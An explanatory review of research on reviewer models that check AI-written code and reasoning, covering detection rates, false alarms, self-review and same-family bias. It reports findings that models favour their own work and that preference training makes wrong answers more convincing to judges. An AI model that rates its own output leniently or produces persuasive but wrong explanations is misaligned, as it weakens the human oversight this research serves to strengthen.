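# How the choice of reviewer model affects whether errors in AI-written code and reasoning are caught

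## What a reviewer model does and how its detection of errors is measured

A reviewer model is a large language model that checks code or reasoning written by another model, called the generator, or by itself. Coding systems now produce more code than people can read carefully. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for automated code review at OpenAI. In a presentation of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer reads every pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared body of code) inside the company.

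Almost any model can return a judgement when asked to review work, but reviewers differ in how many real mistakes they catch and how often they object to work that was fine. A team that picks a reviewer, or accepts the default, is choosing a rate of missed errors and a rate of false alarms, whether or not it checks them.

### A judgement without an answer key

The reviewer gets the task and the proposed solution, but nothing that reveals the correct answer. Researchers then score its judgement against the known answer or the errors they planted. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a generator produces a response r to a problem x, and a reviewer V takes the pair (x, r) and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The reviewers reason in writing before they give the verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up and tells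 the reviewer to act as a teacher marking a student's answer.

Code review usually produces more than a yes-or-no verdict. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the output is a list of findings, each with a file, line range, problem type (such as security or performance), severity and description. A team can turn this list into a verdict by blocking any change with a serious finding, but it can't recover the findings from a verdict of "incorrect" because that doesn't identify the problem.

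### Capability, freshness and difference of model

A reviewer model's capability is how well it solves the kind of tasks it reviews. Zhou and colleagues measure it by having each reviewer attempt every problem 64 times and calculating the share of correct answers. Because this score measures solving rather than reviewing, how capability relates to error detection has to be tested experimentally.

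A review's freshness depends on what the reviewer has already seen. In a same-session review, the generator checks its output in the conversation that produced it, with the instructions, intermediate reasoning and design trade-offs still in its context. A fresh session starts without that conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) could compare the two because the same model can do both.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate the same work differently when it appears in their own turn rather than in a user's message in a new conversation. The ten models tended to rate their own work more favorably when it appeared in their own turn, though not in every setting. When models rated their own code patches in a new conversation, they scored a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was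 in one of the model's earlier turns, and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it. Telling a model that it was the author did not produce the bias. The effect also shrank or vanished when the work came from another model or a person, so a test on a fixed set of examples can overstate how well a model will review its own work in use.

A reviewer model can differ from the model it reviews to varying degrees. Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model judging its own answers, one judging answers from another model in the same family (models from one developer with a shared lineage), and one judging answers from a model in a different family. The usual argument for choosing a reviewer from a different family is that models with different training should miss different errors. This is plausible, but models from different developers may still share training data, and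 even models trained on different data may make the same mistakes.

In practice these properties tend to change together. A programmer who stops asking the generator to review its own work and sends it to another company's best model changes all of them at once, so any of them could explain an improvement. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) acknowledges that its outside reviewers also differed from the generator in capability and ran under different system instructions, so none of its comparisons isolates the effect of a different model. Freshness is also confounded, because a new session may or may not receive the original request along with the work. A subagent, a side session that a coding agent starts, can be fresh without being different if it inherits the model of the session that started it.

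### Two reviewers and a thousand changes

Four counts are enough to measure how well a reviewer that gives verdicts detects errors: defective changes flagged, defective changes passed, sound changes flagged and sound changes passed. The common measures are ratios of these counts.

- Detection rate, or recall: defective changes flagged, divided by all defective changes.
- False alarm rate: sound changes flagged, divided by all sound changes.
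- Precision: defective changes flagged, divided by everything flagged.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of the two is low.

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes to review, of which 100 are defective. Reviewer A catches 60% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Reviewer B catches only 30% of the defective changes but wrongly flags only 2% of the sound ones.

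| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 100) | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms (of 900 sound changes) | 90 | 18 |
| Precision | 40% | 62.5% |
| F1 | 48% | 40.5% |
| Changes passed | 850 | 952 |
| Defects left among them | 40 (4.7%) | 70 (7.4%) |

A programmer who reads the comments will probably prefer B, because most of what B flags is a real defect and most of what A flags is not. The person responsible for the released software will care more that B misses 70 defects while A misses 40. A finds 30 more defects but raises 72 more false alarms, so A is the better reviewer whenever a missed defect does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio of harms is surely far higher than that for code that moves money, but it may well be lower for a throwaway script.

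The break-even point also depends on the share of changes that are defective. If only 10 changes in 1,000 are defective and both reviewers keep their rates, A finds 6 defects with 99 false alarms and B finds 3 with about 20. A is then the better choice only if a missed defect is at least about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A's precision also falls to under 6%, even though A performs the same on each kind of change. Precision figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the share of defective work is similar.

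False alarms also do harm that the arithmetic leaves out. Engineers who use review agents on live code report that noisy comments hamper productivity and slow adoption (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *CR-Bench-v2*). If programmers stop reading A's comments, they get no benefit from its 60%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here because a reviewer that approves everything without reading it scores 90%, compared with 87% for A and 91.2% for B. Zhou and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound work that the reviewer passes. On this measure, A scores 75%, B 64% and the reviewer that approves everything 50%. Lu and colleagues' verifier gain measures how much better the accepted work is than the work as a whole.

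F1 weighs precision and recall equally, which is itself a judgement about how to trade one against the other. Reviewers that flag few problems score badly on it. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of code review over several rounds, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 flagged conservatively, so they had low recall and therefore low F1. Whether that makes them bad reviewers depends on how much harm a missed error does, which F1 doesn't measure. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* partly addresses this with a severity-weighted F1, in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one, and a low-severity finding counts half as much as a medium one.

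### Counting findings instead of verdicts

When a reviewer model returns a list of findings, its false alarm rate cannot be calculated, because nobody can count the places in a program where it could have wrongly reported an error but did not. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real errors, is then the only measure of its false alarms.

In Song's *Cross-Context Review*, each of 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) contained five planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session listed an average of 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not, and missed the other 3.6 errors. Precision was 31.5% and the detection rate was 27.1%.

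Those figures depend on what counts as a match. Song used a scoring rule that gives credit for a nearby line number, shared keywords and the right type of error, so a correct finding in unusual words could fail it. An unmatched finding could also be a real defect that nobody planted. Pereira and colleagues address this problem with two separate scores. Their test consists of real pull requests, each with one defect that was discovered later. The known-defect detection rate is the share of pull requests in which the reviewer finds that defect, and the usefulness rate is the share of comments that either identify that defect or make some other valid point. The two rates can differ widely. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78.0% on usefulness but detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by reading its comments would have had little reason to suspect that it missed most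 of them.

Language models did the matching in that study. The three that Pereira and colleagues tried agreed on which reviewers were better but gave them different scores, so the difference between two reviewers' scores from the same matching model is more informative than either score alone.

The length of a review also affects its detection rate, because a reviewer that lists thirty possible problems will find more real ones than a reviewer that lists three. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), human raters tended to give longer critiques higher ratings for catching a known bug and for completeness, and they scored invented bugs and nitpicks separately. A detection rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer tells good work from bad unless it is reported with some measure of false findings.

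### "Positive" has two opposite meanings

Studies differ in which case they call "positive". Studies of answer-checking usually use the term for a correct answer, so a true positive is a correct answer that the reviewer accepted. Code-review studies, such as *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), usually use it for a defect, so a true positive is a defect that the reviewer found.

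| What happened | Positive = correct answer | Positive = defect |
|---|---|---|
| Defective work flagged | True negative | True positive |
| Defective work passed | False positive | False negative |
| Sound work flagged | False negative | False positive |
| Sound work passed | True positive | True negative |

The detection rate is the true negative rate in Zhou and colleagues' study and one minus the false positive rate in Lu and colleagues' study. In the latter, a rising false positive rate means that more errors are getting through. To a programmer, the same phrase suggests that the reviewer is flagging more correct code as wrong.

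The field of study is not a safe guide to the convention. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether a program met its written requirements, and they made correct code the positive case. The "false negatives" they warn about are correct programs that the reviewer rejected, which are false alarms. (These grew more common when the instructions also asked the model to explain its verdict and propose a fix, so the wording of the request affects the error rates along with the choice of model.)

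Confusion over which case counts as positive affects F1 most, because its value depends on that choice. With defects as the positive case, A scores 48% and B scores 40.5%. With sound changes as the positive case, the same verdicts on the same 1,000 changes give A 92.6% and B 95.2%, so B ranks higher. Balanced accuracy is the same either way.

### Whether checking takes less skill than producing

People come to the choice of reviewer with one of two intuitions, and both have something behind them.

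One view is that checking is easier than producing, so a cheaper and weaker model may be good enough to review. The standard example is Sudoku, where filling the grid can take a long search, but checking a full grid only requires looking along each row, column and box for a repeated number. The same can be true of reasoning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the generator as having to discover a whole sequence of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while the reviewer only has to test whether that sequence holds. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct responses from incorrect ones while remaining unable to write the correct ones. A small experiment supports the proof, using models trained to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of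 a network once. However, those models were trained for that single task, and most reviewers in use are general models following a prompt.

Evidence from harder material points the same way, but it has a limitation. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to frontier mathematics problems and then judged their own steps, with human annotators' judgments as the standard. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper takes as a hopeful sign that reviewers need not be as powerful as the best generators. But a reviewer that approved every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as had been written correctly. A model that does better than this has caught more errors than it raised false alarms, but it may still have missed most of the errors.

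The advantage of checking an answer over producing one also varies with the task. Lu and colleagues point out that checking the product of two matrices offers no shortcut like the one in Sudoku, and that checking an answer about specialised science takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that checking has a little more of an advantage for facts, since picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. It also argues that the phrase "generation-verification gap" covers several distinct phenomena, which is a reason not to assume that a result about Sudoku applies to code.

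The opposing intuition is that a reviewer that could not have solved a problem will miss subtle mistakes in the solution. Zhou and colleagues write that developers commonly use the strongest available models as reviewers based on this assumption. They also observed reviewers working out their own answer and comparing it with the one under review. A reviewer that does this and gets the problem wrong will judge the solution against a wrong answer, and if it makes the same error as the generator, the two answers will agree.

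This view is especially plausible for software. A Sudoku solution can be checked against a few short rules, but no such list exists for a change to a large program. Even a weak model can often confirm a reported bug, such as a crash when the list is empty, by following the code for that one case. Approving the change means claiming that the code is right in every case. Many subtle defects are also omissions, where each line is fine but a necessary check is missing. To notice that the code doesn't handle an empty list, the reviewer has to think of that case unprompted, which is much closer to the skill of writing the function well.

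If checking work is easier than producing it, the detection rate should not fall much as reviewers get smaller and cheaper. If a reviewer instead needs the skill that would have avoided the mistake, the detection rate should fall as reviewers become less capable. It should fall most on the mistakes of strong generators, because those models have already avoided the easy ones.

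## Fifteen models judging one another's answers

Zhou and colleagues tested both predictions by having fifteen models judge one another's answers. Fourteen are open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size): six Qwen models from Alibaba, three Llama models from Meta, three Gemma models from Google and two models from Mistral. The fifteenth is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model both generated answers and reviewed them, which makes 225 generator-reviewer pairings. Zhou and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

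The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems (from school word problems to olympiad questions), 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. None is a programming task.

### How the study scores models and problems

A model's capability in a subject is its pass rate, which is the share of correct answers among its 64 attempts at each problem, averaged over the subject's problems.

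A problem's difficulty score is the average pass rate of the models on it. If five models solve a problem 90% of the time, five 50% and five 10%, its score is 0.5. The scale runs the opposite way from its name, because a high score means an easy problem. It also requires an answer key, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the relevant tests with a substitute that doesn't. They sampled eight answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much the answers disagreed:

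difficulty = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) ÷ log 8

Here pⱼ is the share of the eight samples that gave answer j. Eight identical answers score 0, eight different answers score 1, and an even split between two answers scores one third. The results were consistent with those from the answer key, so a team could use this score to estimate the difficulty of its own unlabelled work.

The researchers selected eight of each generator's 64 attempts at each problem for review, four correct and four incorrect when the generator had produced enough of each. They scored the reviewers by balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%.

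Weak models make mistakes on easy problems, while strong models make them mostly on hard ones, so differences in how often their errors are detected could partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. To compare detection rates across generators, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They then drew one wrong answer per generator for each problem and averaged the results of eight such draws.

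### Reviewers reject correct answers to hard problems

As problems got harder, reviewers rejected more of the correct answers in all three subjects and with every family of models. Their detection rate for errors did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that reviewers work out their own answer and compare it with the one under review. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls in five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the reviewer, stated that two of the six balls would make the bags match, but then gave the correct probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

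To find out how common this was, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reviews of them. In the hard set, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms included a faulty solution of its own. These mistakes became more frequent as difficulty rose, which fits the explanation. But GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in most of the hard set's false alarms, and a faulty solution in a review isn't necessarily the reason for the verdict.

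A reviewer that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than random guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the reviewer always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. When the generator also picks a wrong option, there is an even chance that the two match and the reviewer accepts the answer, so it detects 50% of errors. Its balanced accuracy is then (0 + 50) ÷ 2 = 25%. With ten options, the same reviewer would catch eight in nine wrong answers and score 44%. Balanced accuracy did fall below 50% on the hard language problems, some of which have three options, but not on mathematics or on the knowledge questions, which have ten options.

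Some of the false alarms are debatable. In another published example, the premises state that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out an animal being both. Llama-3.1-8B answered "uncertain" after muddled reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer because it read the premises as refuting the claim. The study counts the rejection as a false alarm, but many human reviewers would have raised the same objection.

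### Strong generators' errors are harder to see

The generator's strength had only a mild effect on how often reviewers accepted correct answers. Most reviewers accepted more than 70% of them whichever model wrote them, and the share approached 100% for the strongest generators. But nearly all reviewers caught a smaller share of errors as generators got stronger, in all three subjects. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B.

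One pair of reviews shows how this can happen. Two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o, solving the same problem, overlooked the case in which both people choose 2, then reasoned correctly from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B checked this solution step by step, agreed that both numbers had to be odd, and accepted it.

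Qwen2.5-72B could solve this problem, since it had done so while reviewing the other answer, but it needed a cue to check the missing case. Llama's contradiction was visible, whereas GPT-4o's error was an omission in otherwise orderly text.

The wider data fit this account. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong answers from all fifteen generators for surface errors: contradictions, slips in basic arithmetic or mathematical facts, and failure to give a final answer. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors, so a reviewer had less to notice in their wrong answers without rethinking the problem.

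The drop from 68% to 17% matters a lot for a team that upgrades its generator but keeps the same reviewer. Suppose the old generator is right 60% of the time and the new one 90%, and the reviewer catches 68% of the old generator's errors and 17% of the new one's, with no false alarms.

| Per 1,000 answers | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 272 | 17 |
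| Wrong answers accepted | 128 | 83 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 82.4% | 91.6% |
| Verifier gain | 22.4 points | 1.6 points |

The new generator is still the better choice because fewer errors get through in total. But the reviewer now removes only a sixth of the errors, down from two thirds with the old generator. A team that relied on the reviewer's earlier record would badly overestimate the share of errors it removes.

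Part of the drop could be because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family. Lu and colleagues found that strong models are more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, so an equally capable reviewer from another developer might have scored higher than 17%. Family can't explain the whole trend, though, because the trend appeared across reviewers from every family.

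Mistakes in the answer key are harder to rule out. If the key is wrong for a problem, even the best generator will seem to fail it, so the problem stays in the comparison. A strong generator then tends to give the correct answer, the reviewer rightly accepts it, and this is counted as a missed error. A weak generator's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong, and the reviewer gets credit for rejecting it. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to avoid marking correct answers wrong because of their format, but all of these compare answers with the same key. The scarcity of surface errors doesn't rule out a faulty key either, because correct answers also contain few of them.

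### What a more capable reviewer adds

On average across all the problems, reviewers that solved more problems also judged more accurately, and the relation was nearly linear. This supports the common practice of choosing a strong model as the reviewer, but the relation changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, reviewing accuracy still rose roughly linearly with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. Even with a correlation that high, the gain in reviewing accuracy can be small. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and reached a balanced accuracy of about 75% as a reviewer, while a model that solved about 50% reached about 70%, so a gap of about 30 points in solving corresponded to a gap of about 5 points in reviewing.

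On hard problems (average pass rate of 10% to 30%), balanced accuracy in mathematics rose at first and then levelled off near 65%, while in the other two subjects it stayed flat. Of the easier mathematics problems in this range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at around 70%. The proposed reason is that even the best reviewers could not solve these problems reliably enough for their extra skill to help.

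On easy problems, reviewing improved steadily with solving until the pass rate reached about 90%. Beyond that point, very small differences in pass rate went with large differences in balanced accuracy. (The paper uses the word "threshold" both for this pattern and for the plateau on hard problems.) On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points, so a team could not have chosen between them using a test of problem-solving. With only fifteen reviewers, it is uncertain exactly where this change occurs, but the comparison between these two models doesn't depend on it.

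Similar evidence comes from a much newer model. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of writing and checking advanced proofs, reasoning errors made up 28% of the errors in GPT-5.5's own proofs and 66% of its errors as a reviewer. The two shares come from different tasks and can't be compared directly, but they fit the paper's conclusion that a model that avoids a mistake in its own work may still overlook it in someone else's. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, including programming tasks.

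Strong models checked answers better than weak ones, but a model that could solve a problem did not always find the errors in another solution to it. This gap between solving and checking was largest for errors that a capable generator had left in otherwise coherent work.

### Where GPT-4o adds little to a 7B reviewer

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a cheaper reviewer, Qwen2.5-7B, by verifier gain, which measures how much a reviewer's filtering raises accuracy. Each reviewer filtered 64 answers per problem. If it rejected all 64, the researchers used the generator's original accuracy instead.

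GPT-4o's advantage shrank in three situations.

- On very easy problems, both reviewers accepted nearly all the correct answers, and there was little left to improve.
- On very hard problems, GPT-4o's extra capability ran into the plateau described above, so it judged only slightly better than the small model.
- When the generator was strong, both reviewers missed most of its errors. In language reasoning, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B actually caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

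The two reviewers performed similarly in these situations because neither helped much, so the result is a weak case for cheap reviewers. In mathematics, the gain from either was about ten percentage points or less. A ten-point gain would still be worth having in many uses, but it was the most that strong generators got, and their typical gain was smaller. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger reviewer can't by itself overcome the difficulty of checking, at least over the range from a 7B model to GPT-4o.

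The choice of reviewer made more difference on problems that were hard but not among the hardest. In a further test, the researchers measured both reviewers' balanced accuracy on half of the problems and used the result to choose a reviewer for the other half. On the hardest problems the two scores were close, so they chose the cheaper model and lost little accuracy. On the next hardest the scores were far apart, and GPT-4o produced substantially more accurate results on the other half. A team can copy this procedure if it has a sample of its own work with known errors. The size of the gain matters too, since a small gap between reviewers may only mean that both are failing.

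### Pairing a small generator with a large reviewer

Reviewers catch more of a weaker generator's errors, so review can bring a small model close to a larger one. Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

That figure comes from a favourable part of the data, 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Over whole subjects, review in most cases closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. The most economical generator size also depended on how hard the problems were. With Qwen3-32B as the reviewer, it was the 2B Gemma model for easy problems, the 9B model for medium ones and the 27B model for hard ones.

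The same 181 problems were used to compare GPT-4o answering the problems itself with GPT-4o reviewing the answers of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies charge by the token.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | GPT-4o tokens per problem | Qwen3-4B tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | none | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | about 483 | none |
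| Qwen3-4B, reviewed by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

As a reviewer, GPT-4o used 2.5 times fewer tokens for the same accuracy. For anyone who runs small models on their own machines and pays for a large one, the saving is probably smaller than the massive one Zhou and colleagues describe. A reviewer has to read the answer it judges, and these answers averaged 551 tokens, so the 193 tokens counted for GPT-4o can't include what it read. Providers generally charge for reading too, though at a lower rate. Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time without any review. GPT-4o's review added 1.6 points, and a team with a tight budget might reasonably do without it.

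### What the final answer leaves out

The study counts an answer as correct whenever its final result matches the key. If a solution reaches the right result by bad reasoning, a reviewer's objection to that reasoning therefore counts as a false alarm. This is most likely on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. Some of the false alarms on hard problems may also be fair criticism. Judging every step separately avoids the problem, but it requires human experts and a different kind of test.

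The restriction matters more for software. Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to hold wherever correctness has a reliable definition, but a change to a large program seldom has a single result to compare with an answer key, and it can be mostly right but wrong in one respect. GPT-4o's missing case in the prime-number problem looks a lot like a forgotten check in a function, so there is reason to think the second finding carries over to code, though the study can't confirm it.

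The paper's models are also old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, and in the main experiments all fifteen answered without the extended reasoning that newer models carry out before they reply. The appendices partly fill this gap by having Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B use extended reasoning to review the same generators. They still accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer of the stronger generators' errors, but their detection rates improved as problems got easier, which had not happened without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning seems to help a reviewer find errors in problems that are within its ability.

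A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, showed the first two patterns again in mathematics. So did Qwen2.5-72B under two other sets of instructions, one that asked it to check step by step and one that made it solve the problem before judging. The detection rate fell as generators got stronger even when the reviewer had already written out its own solution, which might have been expected to make a strong generator's wrong answer easier to notice. These additional tests all varied the reviewer, and the study does not include generators that use extended reasoning, as most frontier models now do.

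### Evidence from newer generators

Nobody appears to have repeated the full fifteen-by-fifteen design with models from 2026, but several studies test parts of it. *Hard2Verify* comes closest to checking the answer-key problem, because human experts decided which parts of a solution were wrong. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged one another's solutions to olympiad problems, and all three caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three. Faulty keys can't explain that result. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were harder to catch, so a model's strength is evidently not the only thing that determines how hard its errors are to catch. The study comes from the same laboratory as the fifteen-model experiment and shares two of its researchers, so it isn't an independent replication.

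*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. The study measured how well three inexpensive models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones after reading the generator's explanation. The generators were three small open models and four larger ones (Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4). The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It also gives equal weight to answers the judge could assess correctly without the explanation and answers it could not. On all five sets of questions, the most accurate generators tended to get the lowest scores, and the judges' loss of accuracy was concentrated in those generators' wrong answers.

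Zhu and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training, during which its size stayed fixed. One late stage teaches the model to produce the kind of response that people prefer. The judges assessed its answers to school mathematics problems. Of the wrong answers that fooled them when they saw only the answer, they recognised 71.7% from the explanation before this stage and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that the training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. If so, errors become harder to catch partly because developers train models to give responses people prefer, and not only because the models become more skilled.

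This evidence has two weaknesses that the fifteen-model study avoids. The generators' wrong answers did not all come from the same problems, although the scoring partly adjusts for difficulty. The judges also had to give a verdict on each explanation without reasoning first, which is a poor way to use a reviewer, and a more careful reviewer might lose less.

A clear difference between generators doesn't prove that capability is the cause. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared wrongly accepted outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with those from frontier laboratories' models, but it explicitly declines to attribute the difference to capability because the samples and procedure also differed. It did not test the strongest generators of 2026 and makes no claim about them. Their errors may or may not be even harder to detect.

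Some newer reviewers err on the side of rejection. In *VerifierBench* (2026), nineteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Writing a checking program is a different task from reading an answer and giving a verdict, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it does mean that the fifteen reviewers' leniency towards strong generators shouldn't be taken as a fixed trait of language models.

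*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical analysis by other researchers of several reviews in a row, takes the finding about strong generators as a premise and derives the practical rule that a reviewer should be tested on the errors its generator actually makes. A reviewer may do very well on artificial errors, or on those of another model, and still accept the mistakes that its own generator tends to produce.

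## Models judging themselves, their relatives and other families

The fifteen-model study varied the strength of the generator and the reviewer but did not examine whether the two were related. Lu and colleagues focused on that relation. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, none of which involves programming. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, scientific and general knowledge, common sense, logic, Sudoku and matrix multiplication.

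The reviewer received only the question and the answer, so a model reviewing its own work did so in a fresh session. Any disadvantage of self-review in this study therefore comes from using the same model twice, not from the model seeing the conversation in which it wrote the answer.

The main comparison uses 21 models in four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Two of the families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from Alibaba, and the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. Many of the cross-family reviews are therefore a poor guide to the effect of switching to another company's model. If related models miss the same errors, the study probably understates how much an unrelated reviewer would help.

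### What the accepted answers are worth

Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the accepted answers, depends on three rates. If the generator is right with probability a, and the reviewer accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

verifier gain = a·t ÷ (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a

The share f is one minus the detection rate. For example, a generator might be right 60% of the time, with two reviewers that both accept 90% of its correct answers. One reviewer accepts 40% of the wrong answers and the other accepts 80%, which could happen if the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the generator.

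| Per 1,000 answers | Accepts 40% of wrong answers | Accepts 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 600) | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | 160 | 320 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 77% | 63% |
| Verifier gain | 17 points | 3 points |

A reviewer that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gain of zero, however strict or lenient it is.

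The calculation applies to a team that discards rejected answers. Lu and colleagues also use it for a generator that keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer, where it gives only an upper limit on the gain. Suppose the generator always solves 600 of 1,000 problems and never solves the other 400. The reviewer that accepts 40% of wrong answers will eventually accept one for nearly every unsolved problem, so accuracy stays at 60%, with no real gain. Most generators are less consistent than this. When the researchers tested retries with 144 generator-reviewer pairs and up to ten attempts per problem, pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more.

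### Strong models accept more of their own errors

Lu and colleagues averaged each reviewer's results separately for its own answers, its family's answers and other families' answers. Models that solved more problems tended to review more accurately. But they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Overall accuracy did not show this because larger models also rejected fewer correct answers.

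Verifier gain was smallest when models reviewed their own work, and it did not grow with solving ability. When models reviewed others in their family, the gain rose slightly with solving ability. It was highest when strong models reviewed work from other families. Self-review added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest of the four families.

Part of this pattern would appear even if models did not favor their own answers, because a strong model's answers leave less room for improvement. The reviewer that accepts 40% of wrong answers gains 17 points with a generator that is right 60% of the time, but only 5 points with one that is right 90% of the time. When a strong model reviews itself, the generator is always strong, while the other families' models are weaker on average.

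This can't explain why strong models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. But nearly all reviewers in Zhou and colleagues' study missed more errors when the generator was strong, so a strong model might miss the same errors in another model's work. The averages don't separate this effect from a specific tendency of models to miss their own errors.

### Solutions that resemble the reviewer's own

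To look beyond family labels, Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were. A small language model converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content and wording. The researchers then compared the two models' embeddings for each problem using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The score for two models is their average similarity over all the problems.

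Twelve of the models formed 24 pairings within families and 108 across them. Reviewers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The researchers repeated the test using the probability that the reviewer model assigns to the generator's text, corrected for text that every model finds predictable. By this measure too, greater similarity went with more accepted errors and, across families, lower gain.

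However, an embedding doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Two strong models solve many of the same problems, which makes their solutions look alike, and the errors they still make are mostly hard to catch. Similarity could therefore correlate with missed errors without causing them.

### Checks that the generator has already made

Lu and colleagues found that the gap between self-review and cross-family review widened in Qwen models after reasoning post-training, a late stage in which models practise solving problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-review, the trained models accepted more wrong answers and their verifier gain fell, but their gain when reviewing other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

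The proposed explanation is that these models already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it found while solving, a second check by the same model will probably miss the rest.

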